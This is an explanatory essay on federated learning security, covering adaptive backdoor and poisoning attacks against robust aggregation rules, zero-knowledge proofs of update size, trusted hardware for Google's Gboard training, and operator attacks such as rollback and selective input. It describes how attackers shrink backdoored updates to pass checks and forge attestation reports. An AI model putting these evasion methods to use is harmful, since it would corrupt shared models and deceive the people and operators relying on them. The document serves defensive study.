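*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attacker that checks each new shared model for signs that the server accepted its last update, then adjusts how heavily it disguises the next one. Against Krum, an ordinary backdoor worked 0.2% of the time on pictures of clothing and 3% on CIFAR-10, while the adaptive one worked 99.8% and 100% of the time. With plain averaging, an ordinary backdoor worked 51% of the time on CIFAR-10, so Krum was worse than no defence against this kind of attacker. Once Krum selects the attacker's update, no other contribution dilutes it. The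 median was the most effective defence, with the adaptive backdoor working 20% of the time on clothing and 29% on CIFAR-10.

This experiment had ten clients, one of which was malicious and took part in every round. That setup resembles a consortium of ten hospitals far more than a phone network, and in such a consortium a single dishonest member would be enough to carry out the attack.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studied untargeted attackers who never communicate with one another. This removes a practical obstacle, since coordinating thousands of hijacked phones is difficult and easy to detect. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, 20% were malicious and 500 clients took part in each round. Accuracy at recognising handwritten characters fell by 61 points under plain averaging, 21 under the trimmed mean, 16 under Multi-Krum and 14 under the median. The tests did not include norm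 bounding on its own.

FLTrust was the most successful defence in that simulation, limiting the fall in accuracy to less than 2 points. The server keeps a small trusted dataset, computes its own update from it, and compares each client's update with that one. Mouri and colleagues object that a federated server isn't supposed to hold clients' data. FLTrust also gives the operator more write authority, because the operator's examples determine which contributions count as normal.

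The shares in these studies are easier to judge as numbers of phones. The last column assumes a network of 10 million phones.

| Study | Kind of attack | Share malicious | Phones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Untargeted, manipulated updates | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Untargeted, poisoned data | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Wen and colleagues | Backdoor | 0.5% of contributions | about 50,000 |
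| Wang and colleagues | Backdoor on rare inputs | 0.5% to 1% | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| McGaughey and colleagues | Adaptive backdoor | 10% | 1 million |
| Mouri and colleagues | Untargeted, no communication | 20% | 2 million |

Mouri and colleagues think that malware could reach a significant share of a network, and they point to real malware that has spread unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already addressed this possibility. They argued that someone able to compromise a tenth or more of the clients, such as an insider at the company that makes the app, could probably also take over the server, and then no combining rule would help.

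The newer attacks therefore leave the 2021 finding about untargeted poisoning of large phone networks mostly intact. But they undermine confidence in the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum when a tenth or a fifth of the clients are hostile, even though these rules should tolerate such shares in theory. This matters for small consortia and for any service where an attacker needs only free accounts, such as one that learns from its users' ratings.

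### The cost to honest minorities

Robust rules can also remove the influence of people who have done nothing wrong. Many Scottish people write "outwith" where others write "outside". Suppose that raising some parameter favours "outside" and lowering it favours "outwith". Five clients send +1 and two dialect speakers send −1. The average is (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43, so the model moves towards "outside", but by less than half the change the majority sent. The median is +1, the same as if the two dialect speakers had not taken part. The trimmed mean, with two updates dropped from each end, is also +1, and Krum would pick one of the majority's updates.

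As in the earlier example with two attackers, the server receives five numbers that agree and two that don't. It can't tell from the numbers why those two differ.

The median can exclude people's contributions even when nobody disagrees with them. If the other five clients never write sentences where "outwith" would fit, their updates for that parameter will be close to 0. The average of five zeros and two −1s is −0.29, so the model begins to learn the word. The median is 0, and it stays at 0 however many rounds the two speakers join, because they never make up half of the cohort.

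Protecting minorities conflicts with stopping edge-case backdoors. Averaging lets a few people teach the model a word that nobody else uses, and for the same reason it lets a few attackers teach it what to suggest after a phrase that nobody else types. Norm bounding limits both groups equally, and taking the median instead of the average stops both.

Experiments partly support this. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out their attackers also removed honest users whose data was unusually diverse. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested defenses without any attack, the median lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and Krum by 39.7, losses due entirely to how the rules treated honest contributions. But these figures are averages over all the test data, so they do not show how much of the loss fell on the clients with the most unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already pointed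 out that Krum's designers assumed everyone's data looked alike, which is plainly false of people's typing.

A common reply is to personalise the model. Each phone trains its own copy of the shared model further on its owner's data, so a Scottish typist's phone learns "outwith" regardless of what the server does. This probably works well for her. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that personalising cannot fix a shared model that attackers have badly corrupted, so the server still needs a robust rule. Personalising also gives her no more say over the shared model, so if her cousin buys a new phone, its keyboard will start without the word.

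The operator could instead train a separate model for Scotland, where "outwith" would be far less unusual. That would give dialect speakers real influence if the region has enough phones. As with the model for Portugal, people in a small population get a weaker privacy guarantee, and each phone has more influence, including any that an attacker controls.

For a keyboard with millions of users, norm bounding seems the better compromise. It leaves every user a small amount of influence, it doesn't reduce accuracy on the CIFAR10 test, and attackers who control a realistic share of the phones can do little general damage. The choice is harder for ten hospitals, because one dishonest hospital could do serious harm if the updates are averaged, even with norm bounding. The median would offer more protection, but if nine of the ten were general hospitals and the last treated only children, it could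 also discard much of what the children's hospital contributed.

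## Checking and removing contributions the server cannot see

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare one client's update with another's, and norm bounding requires the length of each update. Secure aggregation hides this information from the server. Researchers have found ways to screen updates without reading them, but each takes more computing time, gives up some secrecy, or requires trust in another party.

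### Why the server cannot take a median

Suppose three clients have the values 5, 7 and 60, and the client with 60 is an attacker. They use the pairwise masks from the earlier example (31, 58 and 44) and send 94, 20 and 58. The messages add up to 172, or 72 modulo 100, which is the correct total.

Using the median of the three values, 7, would make the attacker's 60 harmless, but the server can't compute that median. The median of the messages is 58, which is meaningless. The total doesn't help, because it would also be 72 if each client had sent 24.

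General-purpose cryptography can calculate a median of hidden numbers, but slowly. In *EIFFeL*, Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) explain that the number of multiplications grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters, and that each one generally needs its own round of communication. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) reports a faster method for clients who train together without a server. With 1,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, one robust rule took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. Most other designs check each update separately against a fixed test instead of comparing updates with each other.

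### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce norm bounding under secure aggregation. Each phone proves that its update is shorter than the bound, and the server discards any update whose proof fails.

Take an update with three parameter changes, 2, 1 and 2, and a bound of 4. (A real system also has to encode negative changes.) The squares add up to 9, so the length is 3 and the update is acceptable. The phone proves this as follows:

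1. It seals each number $w$ in a commitment, $g^{w}h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a secret random number. The server can't work out $w$, and the phone can't change it later.
2. It proves that each sealed number is at least 0 and less than 4. In effect, it shows that the number fits into two binary digits without showing the digits.
3. It seals the squares, 4, 1 and 4, in a second set of commitments and proves that they are the squares of the first three numbers.
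4. The server multiplies the second set together. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the server now holds a commitment to 9:

$$g^{4}h^{a} \cdot g^{1}h^{b} \cdot g^{4}h^{c} = g^{9}h^{a+b+c}$$

5. The phone proves that the number in this last commitment is less than 16, the square of the bound.

Step 2 is needed even though step 5 limits the total, because the sealed numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as the masked values did. If they wrapped round at 101, an attacker could send 10, 1 and 2. The squares add up to 105, which wraps round to 4 and passes the final test. Step 2 prevents this by ruling out the 10.

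The random numbers $r$ in the first set also serve as the masks for secure aggregation. They cancel when the server multiplies the commitments from all the phones, which leaves $g$ raised to the sum of the updates. The server then has to search for that sum. Lycklama and colleagues measured this search at 0.39 seconds for 262,000 parameters, although Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, suspect that it would take a lot of computation.

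The proofs take the most computation and bandwidth. For an update of that size, a phone's share of the work took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a slow one. The upload grew to 75 megabytes, 72 times its normal size, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. The times and the upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For a keyboard model with 3 million, the slow machine would need more than an hour and a half, and the upload would be about 860 megabytes. Checking a cohort of 6,500 clients would take the test server about 400 hours per round, although an operator could spread that work over many machines.

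The proofs take much less computation if the server limits each parameter separately instead of the length of the whole update. The phones seal all their numbers first, and the server then picks a random sample to check. If an attacker has exceeded the limit on 0.5% of the parameters, a sample of about 3,700 will miss all of them only once in 100 million attempts. Sampling cut the fast machine's work from 154 seconds to 9, but the upload was still 48 times its normal size. Sampling also gives little protection against an attacker who exceeds the limit on only a few parameters.

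The server still has to choose a bound without seeing any updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that each phone report the length of its update openly, and that the server set the bound at 1.5 times the median length. A phone can misreport the length of its update, but the median barely moves unless about half of the phones lie. The reported lengths reveal little about what anyone typed.

### Removing a bad update without stopping the round

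A malicious phone could also make the total meaningless by using inconsistent masks. RoFL detects this, but the server must then abandon the round and try again with other phones. An attacker who keeps getting selected could stop the training.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system, EIFFeL, identifies the offending clients and leaves them out. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and distributes them among the other clients, who check the proof together. The shares contain enough redundancy to correct false answers if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious (at most 32 in a cohort of 100). The server can use any test of a single update that it can write as additions and multiplications, not only a limit on the update's length.

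With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits in 2.4 seconds per round. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so a cohort of 6,500 would require each phone to do more than 4,000 times as much work. Clients must also register identities on a public bulletin board, whereas Gboard's phones take part anonymously.

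EIFFeL gives clients unusual control over which updates are admitted. The server has to publish its test, so a client can check its own update before sending it. If the server wrongly rejects a valid update, the client can point to the public record, and the honest clients will refuse to finish the round. But clients can contest only how the server applies the test, so dialect speakers have no grounds for complaint if the operator publishes a test that their updates tend to fail.

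*OLYMPIA* (2023) describes another protocol, ACORN, which combines zero-knowledge proofs with a design in which each phone exchanges masks with only a few others. One version of ACORN only detects bad updates, while the other removes them. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) report in *Armadillo* that the version that removes them needs 9 to 13 exchanges with the phones for a cohort of 1,000, and the server has to wait for slow phones at every exchange. Their own system, Armadillo, needs three exchanges for any size of cohort, but about 1.6 times as much computing on each phone as ACORN.

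Armadillo protects updates from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn them, not from one that breaks the protocol. RoFL claims protection against a malicious server too, but Ma and colleagues object that nobody has proved this for RoFL or ACORN once the input checks are included. An operator that adds screening to secure aggregation should therefore not assume that the original privacy guarantee still holds in full.

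### Two servers that check together

Checking is much cheaper if two servers share the work and don't collude. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's *Prio* (2017), each client splits its value into random shares, one per server. With two servers and arithmetic modulo 100, three clients with the values 7, 12 and 5 might do this:

| Client | Value | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
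| 1 | 7 | 61 | 46 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 82 |
| 3 | 5 | 95 | 10 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 24 | 86 | 38 |

Each server sees only random-looking numbers. When they add their totals, 86 and 38, they get 124, or 24 modulo 100.

To screen a value, the servers need to do arithmetic on numbers that neither of them has. Suppose $x$ must be 0 or 1, which holds exactly when $x(x-1) = 0$. Each server can add its own shares without help, but multiplying requires both servers' shares. The client therefore does the multiplications itself and sends the servers shares of the results, encoded as a polynomial. The servers check the polynomial at one random point, and a client who cheated on any multiplication will almost certainly fail the check. EIFFeL borrowed this kind of proof from Prio. For a test with 4,000 multiplications and the 56-bit numbers that EIFFeL uses, a false proof would pass less than once in a trillion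 attempts.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that these proofs perform about a thousand times as well as zkSNARKs, a widely used general-purpose kind. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) reports that ELSA, a later two-server protocol for federated learning, also handles tight bandwidth limits, which Prio, RoFL and EIFFeL do not.

Prio keeps updates secret as long as one of the servers is honest, but screening them requires both to be honest. A dishonest server can't read an update by itself, but it could help a bad update pass the check.

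Finding a suitable second server is the main obstacle. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, call the arrangement unrealistic because a second, independent organisation would have to do as much work as the first to train a model it may not want. Lycklama and colleagues heard from companies that had struggled to set this up even with an outside non-profit.

Some schemes described as "verifiable" check only the servers. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) presents a scheme that needs just 18 milliseconds of computing per user for 20,000 parameters, but it assumes that users follow the protocol, so it would not stop poisoning.

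### Comparing small groups

The server can also divide the cohort into groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. *DSFL* (2025) combines grouping with two servers. Grouping requires no proofs from the phones, but it reveals more about them to the server.

Suppose a cohort of 6,500 contains six attackers. If the server forms 100 groups of 65, the attackers can corrupt at most six group averages, which will have little effect on the median of the averages. If it forms ten groups of 650, they will corrupt an average of 4.7, nearly half. Smaller groups are therefore safer against poisoning, but a group of 65 hides each person's update among only 64 others, instead of the 6,499 others in the whole cohort.

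Grouping also weakens the noise that phones add for distributed differential privacy. If the noise in the full total has a standard deviation of seven times the clipping bound, the noise in the total for a group of 65 has a standard deviation of only 0.7 times the bound. The privacy budget $\rho$ against a server that sees the group totals is then 100 times as large.

Grouping doesn't protect against large numbers of attackers, either. If 1% of the cohort is malicious, those 65 attackers will reach about 48 of the 100 groups, and one attacker who sends a large enough update can spoil a whole group. The honest people in that group also lose their influence for the round.

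For speakers of a common dialect, though, a median of groups works better than a median of individuals. If a tenth of the cohort writes "outwith", nearly every group will contain some of them and the median will reflect their updates. The median won't reflect a word that only four people write, because at least 96 of the 100 groups will contain none of them.

### Screening inside protected hardware

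A trusted execution environment could decrypt the updates, apply any of the usual rules, such as taking a median, and release only the result, so the server's owner would not see any individual update. Everyone would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program running inside it. Zhou warns that such hardware is not always available and that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from it through side channels, such as the timing of its operations.

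The hardware could also be on the client's side. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes TrustFL, in which each client trains inside a protected area that signs the resulting update. The server checks the signatures of a few clients chosen at random. Clients must declare their completed rounds before they learn whether the server will check them. If the server checked 10% of clients each round, a client that cheated in 20 rounds would have a 12% chance of escaping every check.

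Google's newer system for Gboard computes the updates in the data centre, so an attacker can no longer write one by hand and can only supply false text.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that an update is small does not show why the client sent it. Ma and colleagues state that malicious clients can still misreport their values within the permitted range. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor can therefore shrink the update to fit the bound and attach a valid proof.

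Lycklama and colleagues tested how well this worked for an attacker who controlled one client in every round, out of 30 clients for handwritten digits and 40 for photographs. With a suitable bound, backdoors on common inputs, such as an ordinary handwritten 7, worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. Backdoors on rare inputs worked much more often. The model read half of the European-style 7s, which have a bar through them, as 1s after 75 rounds, and it classified half of the pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after 500 rounds.

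When there was a bound, an attacker who took part only once failed in both cases. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that bounds are worthwhile in practice, because an attacker would need more than 1% of all clients to take part in round after round. To match the digit experiment, someone would have to control about 330,000 phones out of 10 million. This suggests that an attack like the one on European 7s would be difficult, but the experiments did not test how few phones would be enough to target a phrase that almost nobody types.

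Tighter tests won't solve this problem, since they would also reject honest people's rare examples.

### Finding the culprit

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* notes that secure aggregation hides the source of an update as well as its value. An operator who discovers a backdoor therefore can't tell which client planted it, and can't subtract that client's contribution because the server only had the sum.

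Storing every update would only partly help the server remove a bad one. Once a bad update enters the model, every later client starts training from the corrupted version, so subtracting that update would leave behind whatever later updates had built on it.

A consortium can keep better records than a network of phones. *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends giving each participant a certificate that the operator can revoke. It also recommends logging who took part in each round and where the operator stored each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

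Such logs can sometimes reveal a culprit even though the updates stay secret. Suppose the server picks five of ten hospitals at random for each round, and the model gets clearly worse in seven particular rounds. If one hospital caused the damage in all seven, there is about a 3% chance that any other hospital also took part in all of them. This works only if the damage is visible in individual rounds, which isn't the case for a backdoor introduced slowly. Gboard's server couldn't use this method because it doesn't identify individual phones.

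### Going back to an earlier model

If the operator cannot identify the culprit, it can return to a checkpoint from before the attack and train again. If a fault enters in round 1,200 and the engineers find it at the start of round 3,000, they lose 1,800 rounds of training. At the pace of Gboard's Portuguese model for Brazil, that is nearly 13 days.

With 6,500 phones in each round, those rounds contain 11.7 million contributions. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones would have made about 1,170 of them. The operator throws away all 11.7 million because it can't tell which ones came from the attacker.

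The loss is greater if checkpoints are sparse. With one only every 500 rounds, the operator would have to go back to round 1,000 and lose 1,999 rounds. The operator also has to work out when the fault began. With a checkpoint every 100 rounds, engineers could test the one from the middle of the run, then the one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and keep halving until they found where it began, in about five tests. But a backdoor that grows over 500 rounds has no clear starting point, so they should go back well before the first checkpoint where they notice it.

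Retraining also gives the attacker another chance, because the hostile phones can still take part. Before retraining, the operator needs to change something, such as the bound or the admission checks. People whose phones contribute again lose more privacy if anyone has seen the discarded models.

Continued training is sometimes enough to remove a fault. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments without a bound, honest updates almost erased a backdoor on common inputs within a few rounds of a single attack, but a backdoor on rare digits lasted at least 200 rounds. Continuing to train is therefore reasonable for a fault that many users' typing will correct, but not for one that hardly anyone will encounter.

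RoFL can start the next round while the server is still checking the previous one, which made training 18% to 39% faster in two tests. If a proof turns out to be invalid, the server goes back a single round, so a failed proof does much less harm than a hidden backdoor.

The right combination depends mainly on which attack the operator expects.

| Threat | Suitable combination | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
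| A few phones send enormous updates | Secure aggregation with proofs of a bound | Much larger uploads and slow checking |
| Clients sabotage the protocol to stop training | A protocol that removes bad clients, such as Armadillo | Assumes that the server follows the protocol |
| One or two of ten hospitals send harmful updates | Clients checking each other as in EIFFeL, with certificates and logs | Updates that pass the test can still do harm |
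| A small share of phones send harmful updates, and the phones can't produce proofs | Secure aggregation in small groups, then a median | Less secrecy, and very rare words disappear |
| Attackers write their updates by hand | Protected hardware that computes the updates | Trust in the manufacturer, and false data still gets in |
| The operator may try to read updates while screening them | Two independent servers | Someone has to run the second server |
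| A slow backdoor on rare inputs | A bound, tests of sensitive phrases before release, and frequent checkpoints | Testers find only the phrases they think of |

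## Making the operator's processing checkable from outside

Clipping, noise and robust aggregation rules protect people only if the server applies them, and for years nobody outside Google could check that Gboard's server did. Daly and colleagues at Google acknowledged in 2024 that federated learning systems offered "little in the way of verifiability of server-side computations". The privacy budgets of more than 30 keyboard models depended on the server actually adding the noise.

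Google's newer Gboard system, which trains on encrypted uploads, lets outsiders check much of this processing. Daly and colleagues described the system in September 2026. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Google had earlier used the same approach to find new words that people were typing in Gboard.

### How a phone checks a server

The training programs run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which Meta's Papaya also uses. A TEE is a hardware-protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so someone who controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data. Google uses TEEs from AMD and Intel.

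Encrypted memory would be little help if the program inside sent everyone's messages to Google, so a phone also needs to check which program is running. The processor calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It then uses a key certified by the chip maker to sign a report containing the hash. This process, called remote attestation, lets the phone check the server, whereas Gboard's older attestation works in the other direction.

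According to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), a phone in Meta's analytics system sends data only after checking that the server program's hash matches the one published with the source code, that the program started with valid settings, and that the encryption keys come from inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Without the last check, the operator could show the phone a genuine attestation report and then substitute its own keys.

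A hash is only useful if outsiders can connect it to code they can read. Google publishes its system's source code in a form that anyone can compile into the same program, with the same hash.

### From upload to model

A phone cannot check the training program directly, because the program may not start until days after the upload. Google therefore puts a key service between them. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain this service in most detail, for a sister system that produces statistics instead of models. For keyboard training, the steps are as follows:

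1. Google writes an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process an upload, and records it in a public transparency log. The log also contains the key service's own software.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from the key service. It checks that the service runs in a TEE and that the log contains both the service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. It has no further part in the training.
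4. Google starts the training program in another TEE, which sends the key service a report of the code it is running.
5. If the report matches the policy, the key service hands over the decryption keys.
6. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the anonymised result to Google's engineers.

The log stops Google from showing researchers a harmless policy and everyone else a different one. Google also can't swap the policy after the upload. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which sets out the original design, explains that the phone includes the policy when it encrypts the upload's key, so the key can't be decrypted under another policy.

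For a training run, the policy contains the full text of the Python program and the hashes of the software that runs it. A sample policy in the 2026 paper also caps the privacy budget $\rho$ at 0.58, and the program stops if it calculates a value above the cap. One TEE runs the program and passes some of the work to other TEEs after checking their reports too. Google's experiments used as few as 14 machines.

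If Google's engineers think of a new use for people's typing, this arrangement lets them run it on earlier uploads only if the policy already allowed it. Otherwise, they have to publish a new policy and collect new data.

### Keys that expire

The key service erases each key after a set time, and the upload is then unreadable even to an approved program. If collection runs from day $x$ to day $y$ and keys last 30 days, the program can produce results for

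$$30 - (y - x)$$

days after collection ends. When Google collected data over six days, that left 24 days for training, because the first uploads expired on day 30. A run of three weeks would leave at most nine days for collection.

A program can't get around the limit by copying the data into a new file with a later expiry date, because the key service won't release an input key that expires before the output key.

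But the key service has no trustworthy clock and has to take the time from Google's machines. It records the latest time it has seen, and that record can only move forward. Cheu and colleagues argue that Google has good reason to keep the clock accurate. If it is far behind, new keys will already have expired when phones receive them, and phones won't upload. If it is far ahead, new keys won't be valid yet, and the service will erase the keys to earlier uploads. An operator that had finished collecting data would have less reason to let the clock advance, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify the expiry.

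### Why a failed run cannot restart anywhere

The key service also controls where training can restart after a failure. In an example from the 2026 paper, a program releases a model every ten rounds and saves an encrypted recovery file after every round. When the program fails during round 206, the key service allows a restart from the files saved after rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

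The last model that Google's engineers saw came from round 200. If the program restarted from round 203, it would repeat rounds 204 and 205, whose results nobody had seen, and the next model to leave the TEE would be the first one for round 210. If the program restarted from round 195, it would produce a second model for round 200, with fresh noise.

Fresh noise makes a second copy dangerous. Suppose a total is 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. One noisy result says little about whether the total was 100 or 105. But someone who could repeat the release 100 times could average the results, and the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only

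$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100}} = 1$$

To enforce the rule, the key service records which recovery file belongs to the latest released model, and the program can release a model only if it updates that record at the same time. The service keeps the record in the same protected memory as the decryption keys, so Google can't erase it and start again without also destroying the keys and making the uploads unreadable.

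The rule also limits the operator's ability to undo changes. Engineers could retrain the older system from a checkpoint saved before an attack, but the new one would not let them repeat those rounds on the same uploads. Google could still ship an earlier model that it had already released from the TEE, or start a new run with new data.

### Results for the English keyboard

Daly and colleagues ran a live test comparing the new system's English model with the production model, with 3.5 million phones in each group. People typed about as fast and changed about as many words with either model. The new model had a privacy budget of $\rho = 0.215$, against 0.641 for the production model when calculated for the same noise method. With the simple conversion used earlier, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the production model. Training the new model took three weeks instead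 of two months.

Most of the privacy gain comes from better scheduling, which is possible because all the data is available before training starts. In a comparison over 5,000 rounds with 6,500 places each, the program had 32.5 million places to fill from 11.8 million uploads, or about 2.75 per upload, so no phone had to contribute more than three times. The program could also leave at least 1,822 rounds between two contributions from the same phone, compared with 561 in the older system. To reach a privacy budget of 0.232, it needed noise of 5.16 times the clipping bound, while the older system would have needed 9.54 times.

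The largest model that Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, which phones could still handle. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may require graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

### Which powers moved

| Power | When phones did the training | With encrypted uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The phone computes an update | The phone supplies text, and a program in the data centre computes the update |
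| Admit | The server picks from the phones that are ready | The program schedules the uploads that Google gives it |
| Combine | Google applies the rule out of public view | A published program applies the rule |
| Release | Google decides | Google decides |
| Undo | Google can retrain from any checkpoint it kept | The key service blocks some restarts |

Outsiders gained the most from this change, since even a researcher who doesn't own an Android phone can now read the program that turns people's typing into a keyboard model. Phone owners' only control is still the opt-out. Their phone's software checks that the log contains the policy, but not whether they would approve of it.

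An operator such as Google can also keep part of the process private, by loading secret settings into the program when it starts and applying a secret transformation to each person's data before training. Auditors can see where the program uses the settings and the transformation, and confirm that they cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. But a secret transformation could, in principle, delete every sentence that mentions a competitor without breaking that guarantee.

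The sister system has a similar gap. It uses a language model inside a TEE to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and releases noisy totals. Cheu and colleagues leave the details of the sorting step out of the access policy because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on them. An analyst could therefore change the question from "What is this recording about?" to "Is the speaker criticising Google?" without changing the policy. The analyst would still learn only noisy totals, but would be using people's recordings to answer a question those people had never seen.

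The log does not cover what happens after the model leaves the TEE. The published program may show that Google trained a model to predict the next word, but not whether the model works well in a keyboard or what Google later does with it.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

All of these checks rely on the processor to protect secrets and produce accurate reports. In 2025, researchers disclosed two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from TEEs using a device fitted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a full fix requires changes to the processor, but that machines in a guarded data centre are harder to attack. Guarding the data centre is a good defence against thieves, but it is less reassuring here because Google controls its own data centres and is also the company whose processing the phones are meant to check.

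Other attacks don't require opening the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, the technology behind its TEEs. An attacker with that secret can forge attestation reports for any version of the chip's firmware. Google's sample policy requires a minimum firmware version, but a forged report can state a false version that meets the requirement. The attack requires full control of the host machine, which a data centre's operator already has.

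AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on an earlier flaw that it had already disclosed. That flaw explains how the attack works, but the forged reports are still just as convincing. The simplest remedy would probably be for a key service to refuse reports from that generation of chips.

TEEs can also leak information without anyone breaking into them. Cheu and colleagues list encrypted data length, program timing and memory access patterns as side channels that their system does not yet block. The length of an upload might suggest how much someone had typed. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 announcement, Google has added secure aggregation inside the TEE for analytics, so that no individual's raw data appears in the server's memory. This would be hard to do for keyboard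 training, because the program has to read each person's text to compute an update.

Finally, Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker does not collude with the operator. A phone owner who once had to trust Google now has to trust that Google and a chip maker will not cheat together, and that Google will not exploit a flaw in the chips. This is still an improvement, because under the older system Google could have skipped the noise by changing its own server code, while cheating now would require an attack on its own machines or another company's help.

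### Choosing what goes in

Even a perfect TEE depends on its operator for data. In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two attacks on federated learning that exploit this dependence. The operator can withhold some clients' messages from the TEE, which they call input manipulation, or restart the TEE from an old copy of its saved state, which is a rollback.

Together, these let an operator read an individual update. Suppose three clients send 7, 12 and 5, and the TEE releases the average, 8. The operator rolls the TEE back, withholds the third client's message and gets a new average of 9.5. The missing value is

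$$3 \times 8 - 2 \times 9.5 = 5$$

Noise would make the answer less exact, but an operator who could repeat the attack could average the noise away. Google's restart rule prevents this by barring the release of the same round twice. Wu and colleagues examined an earlier Google design that used an append-only ledger. They agreed that it resisted replay but found it still open to biased selection.

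To show what biased selection can do, they simulated 100 clients training a model on pictures of vehicles. The server excluded 25 clients who had pictures of trucks, and the model became bad at recognising trucks. Without knowing in advance who had those pictures, the server could leave out different groups, compare the resulting models, roll back and try again.

Google's new system would probably make this harder, because the operator can't see the text or repeat a released round. But the operator knows which uploads each round uses and runs the storage they pass through. It could leave out uploads that arrived at certain times, or from certain places if it knew where they came from, and the published program would still look fair to anyone who read it.

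The operator could also change what the model learns by adding fake uploads, although these would not expose the real ones, because the program adds all the noise itself. If Google wanted the keyboard to favour a particular product, it could feed a million made-up sentences to a correctly working program, and nothing unusual would appear in the log.

Wu and colleagues propose to spread the work over several servers with TEEs. With five servers, of which at most two are malicious, the leading server must hear from at least three before it combines the updates. At least one of the three is honest and will report any updates that the leader left out. They tested the design with up to 3,400 clients on 50 cloud machines. The design stops a server from ignoring real clients, but Wu and colleagues assume that something else keeps fake ones out. It also depends on no single company controlling the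 servers, since Google, for example, could make all five behave the same way.

### Letting phones audit the server

Phones could do some of this checking. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) proposes that randomly chosen phones audit the server in every round.

DP-FTRL, the algorithm Google uses to add noise, needs a record of its earlier noise and of who has taken part. If the TEE saves this record outside its protected memory, the operator can copy it and run two versions of the same round. If the TEE keeps the record only in that memory, a crash destroys it. The operator could then pretend that the TEE had crashed, tell honest phones that training was starting again, and secretly continue the old run with phones it controls.

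Google's key service avoids saved copies by keeping its record in the memory of several machines at once. Takagi and Hasegawa object that such designs stop working if most of the machines crash, and that they put a lot of complicated code inside the TEE, where any mistake is dangerous. If most of the key service's machines crashed, the uploads would become unreadable and Google would have to collect them again.

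In the system they propose, the TEE produces a signed proof of its current state, and the selected phones check that the proof is valid and that the server has not gone back to an older state. The TEE completes the round only after they approve. A dishonest server would need auditors that it controls. If it controls 10% of all phones and the system picks eight auditors at random, the chance that all eight belong to the server is

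$$0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$$

or one in 100 million. (A real system would need more auditors, because some phones drop out.)

The phones could stop a round when the server misbehaves, which Gboard's phones have never been able to do. But the calculation depends on a trusted directory of phones that keeps the share of corrupt ones below a known limit. Gboard's phones take part anonymously, so Google would have to introduce such a directory, and someone else would have to run it, because otherwise Google could register as many fake auditors as it liked. The phones would also check only whether the server followed the training procedure, not whether the model was worth training.

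### Who reads the log

A public log deters cheating only if someone might read it. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* says that Google released its code to encourage outsiders to verify its claims, but it is unclear how many have done so.

The closest thing to an outside check is an audit of Private AI Compute, a related system that runs large AI models in the cloud for phone users. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review it in 2025. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the company reviewed the overall design, then examined selected components in detail, including the code for attestation and encryption. NCC Group considered its coverage reasonable overall but noted limits for some components, including attestation and the transparency log. Google calls the audit a "foundational step" and promises more independent checks later. There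 appears to be no comparable public audit of the system that trains Gboard's models.

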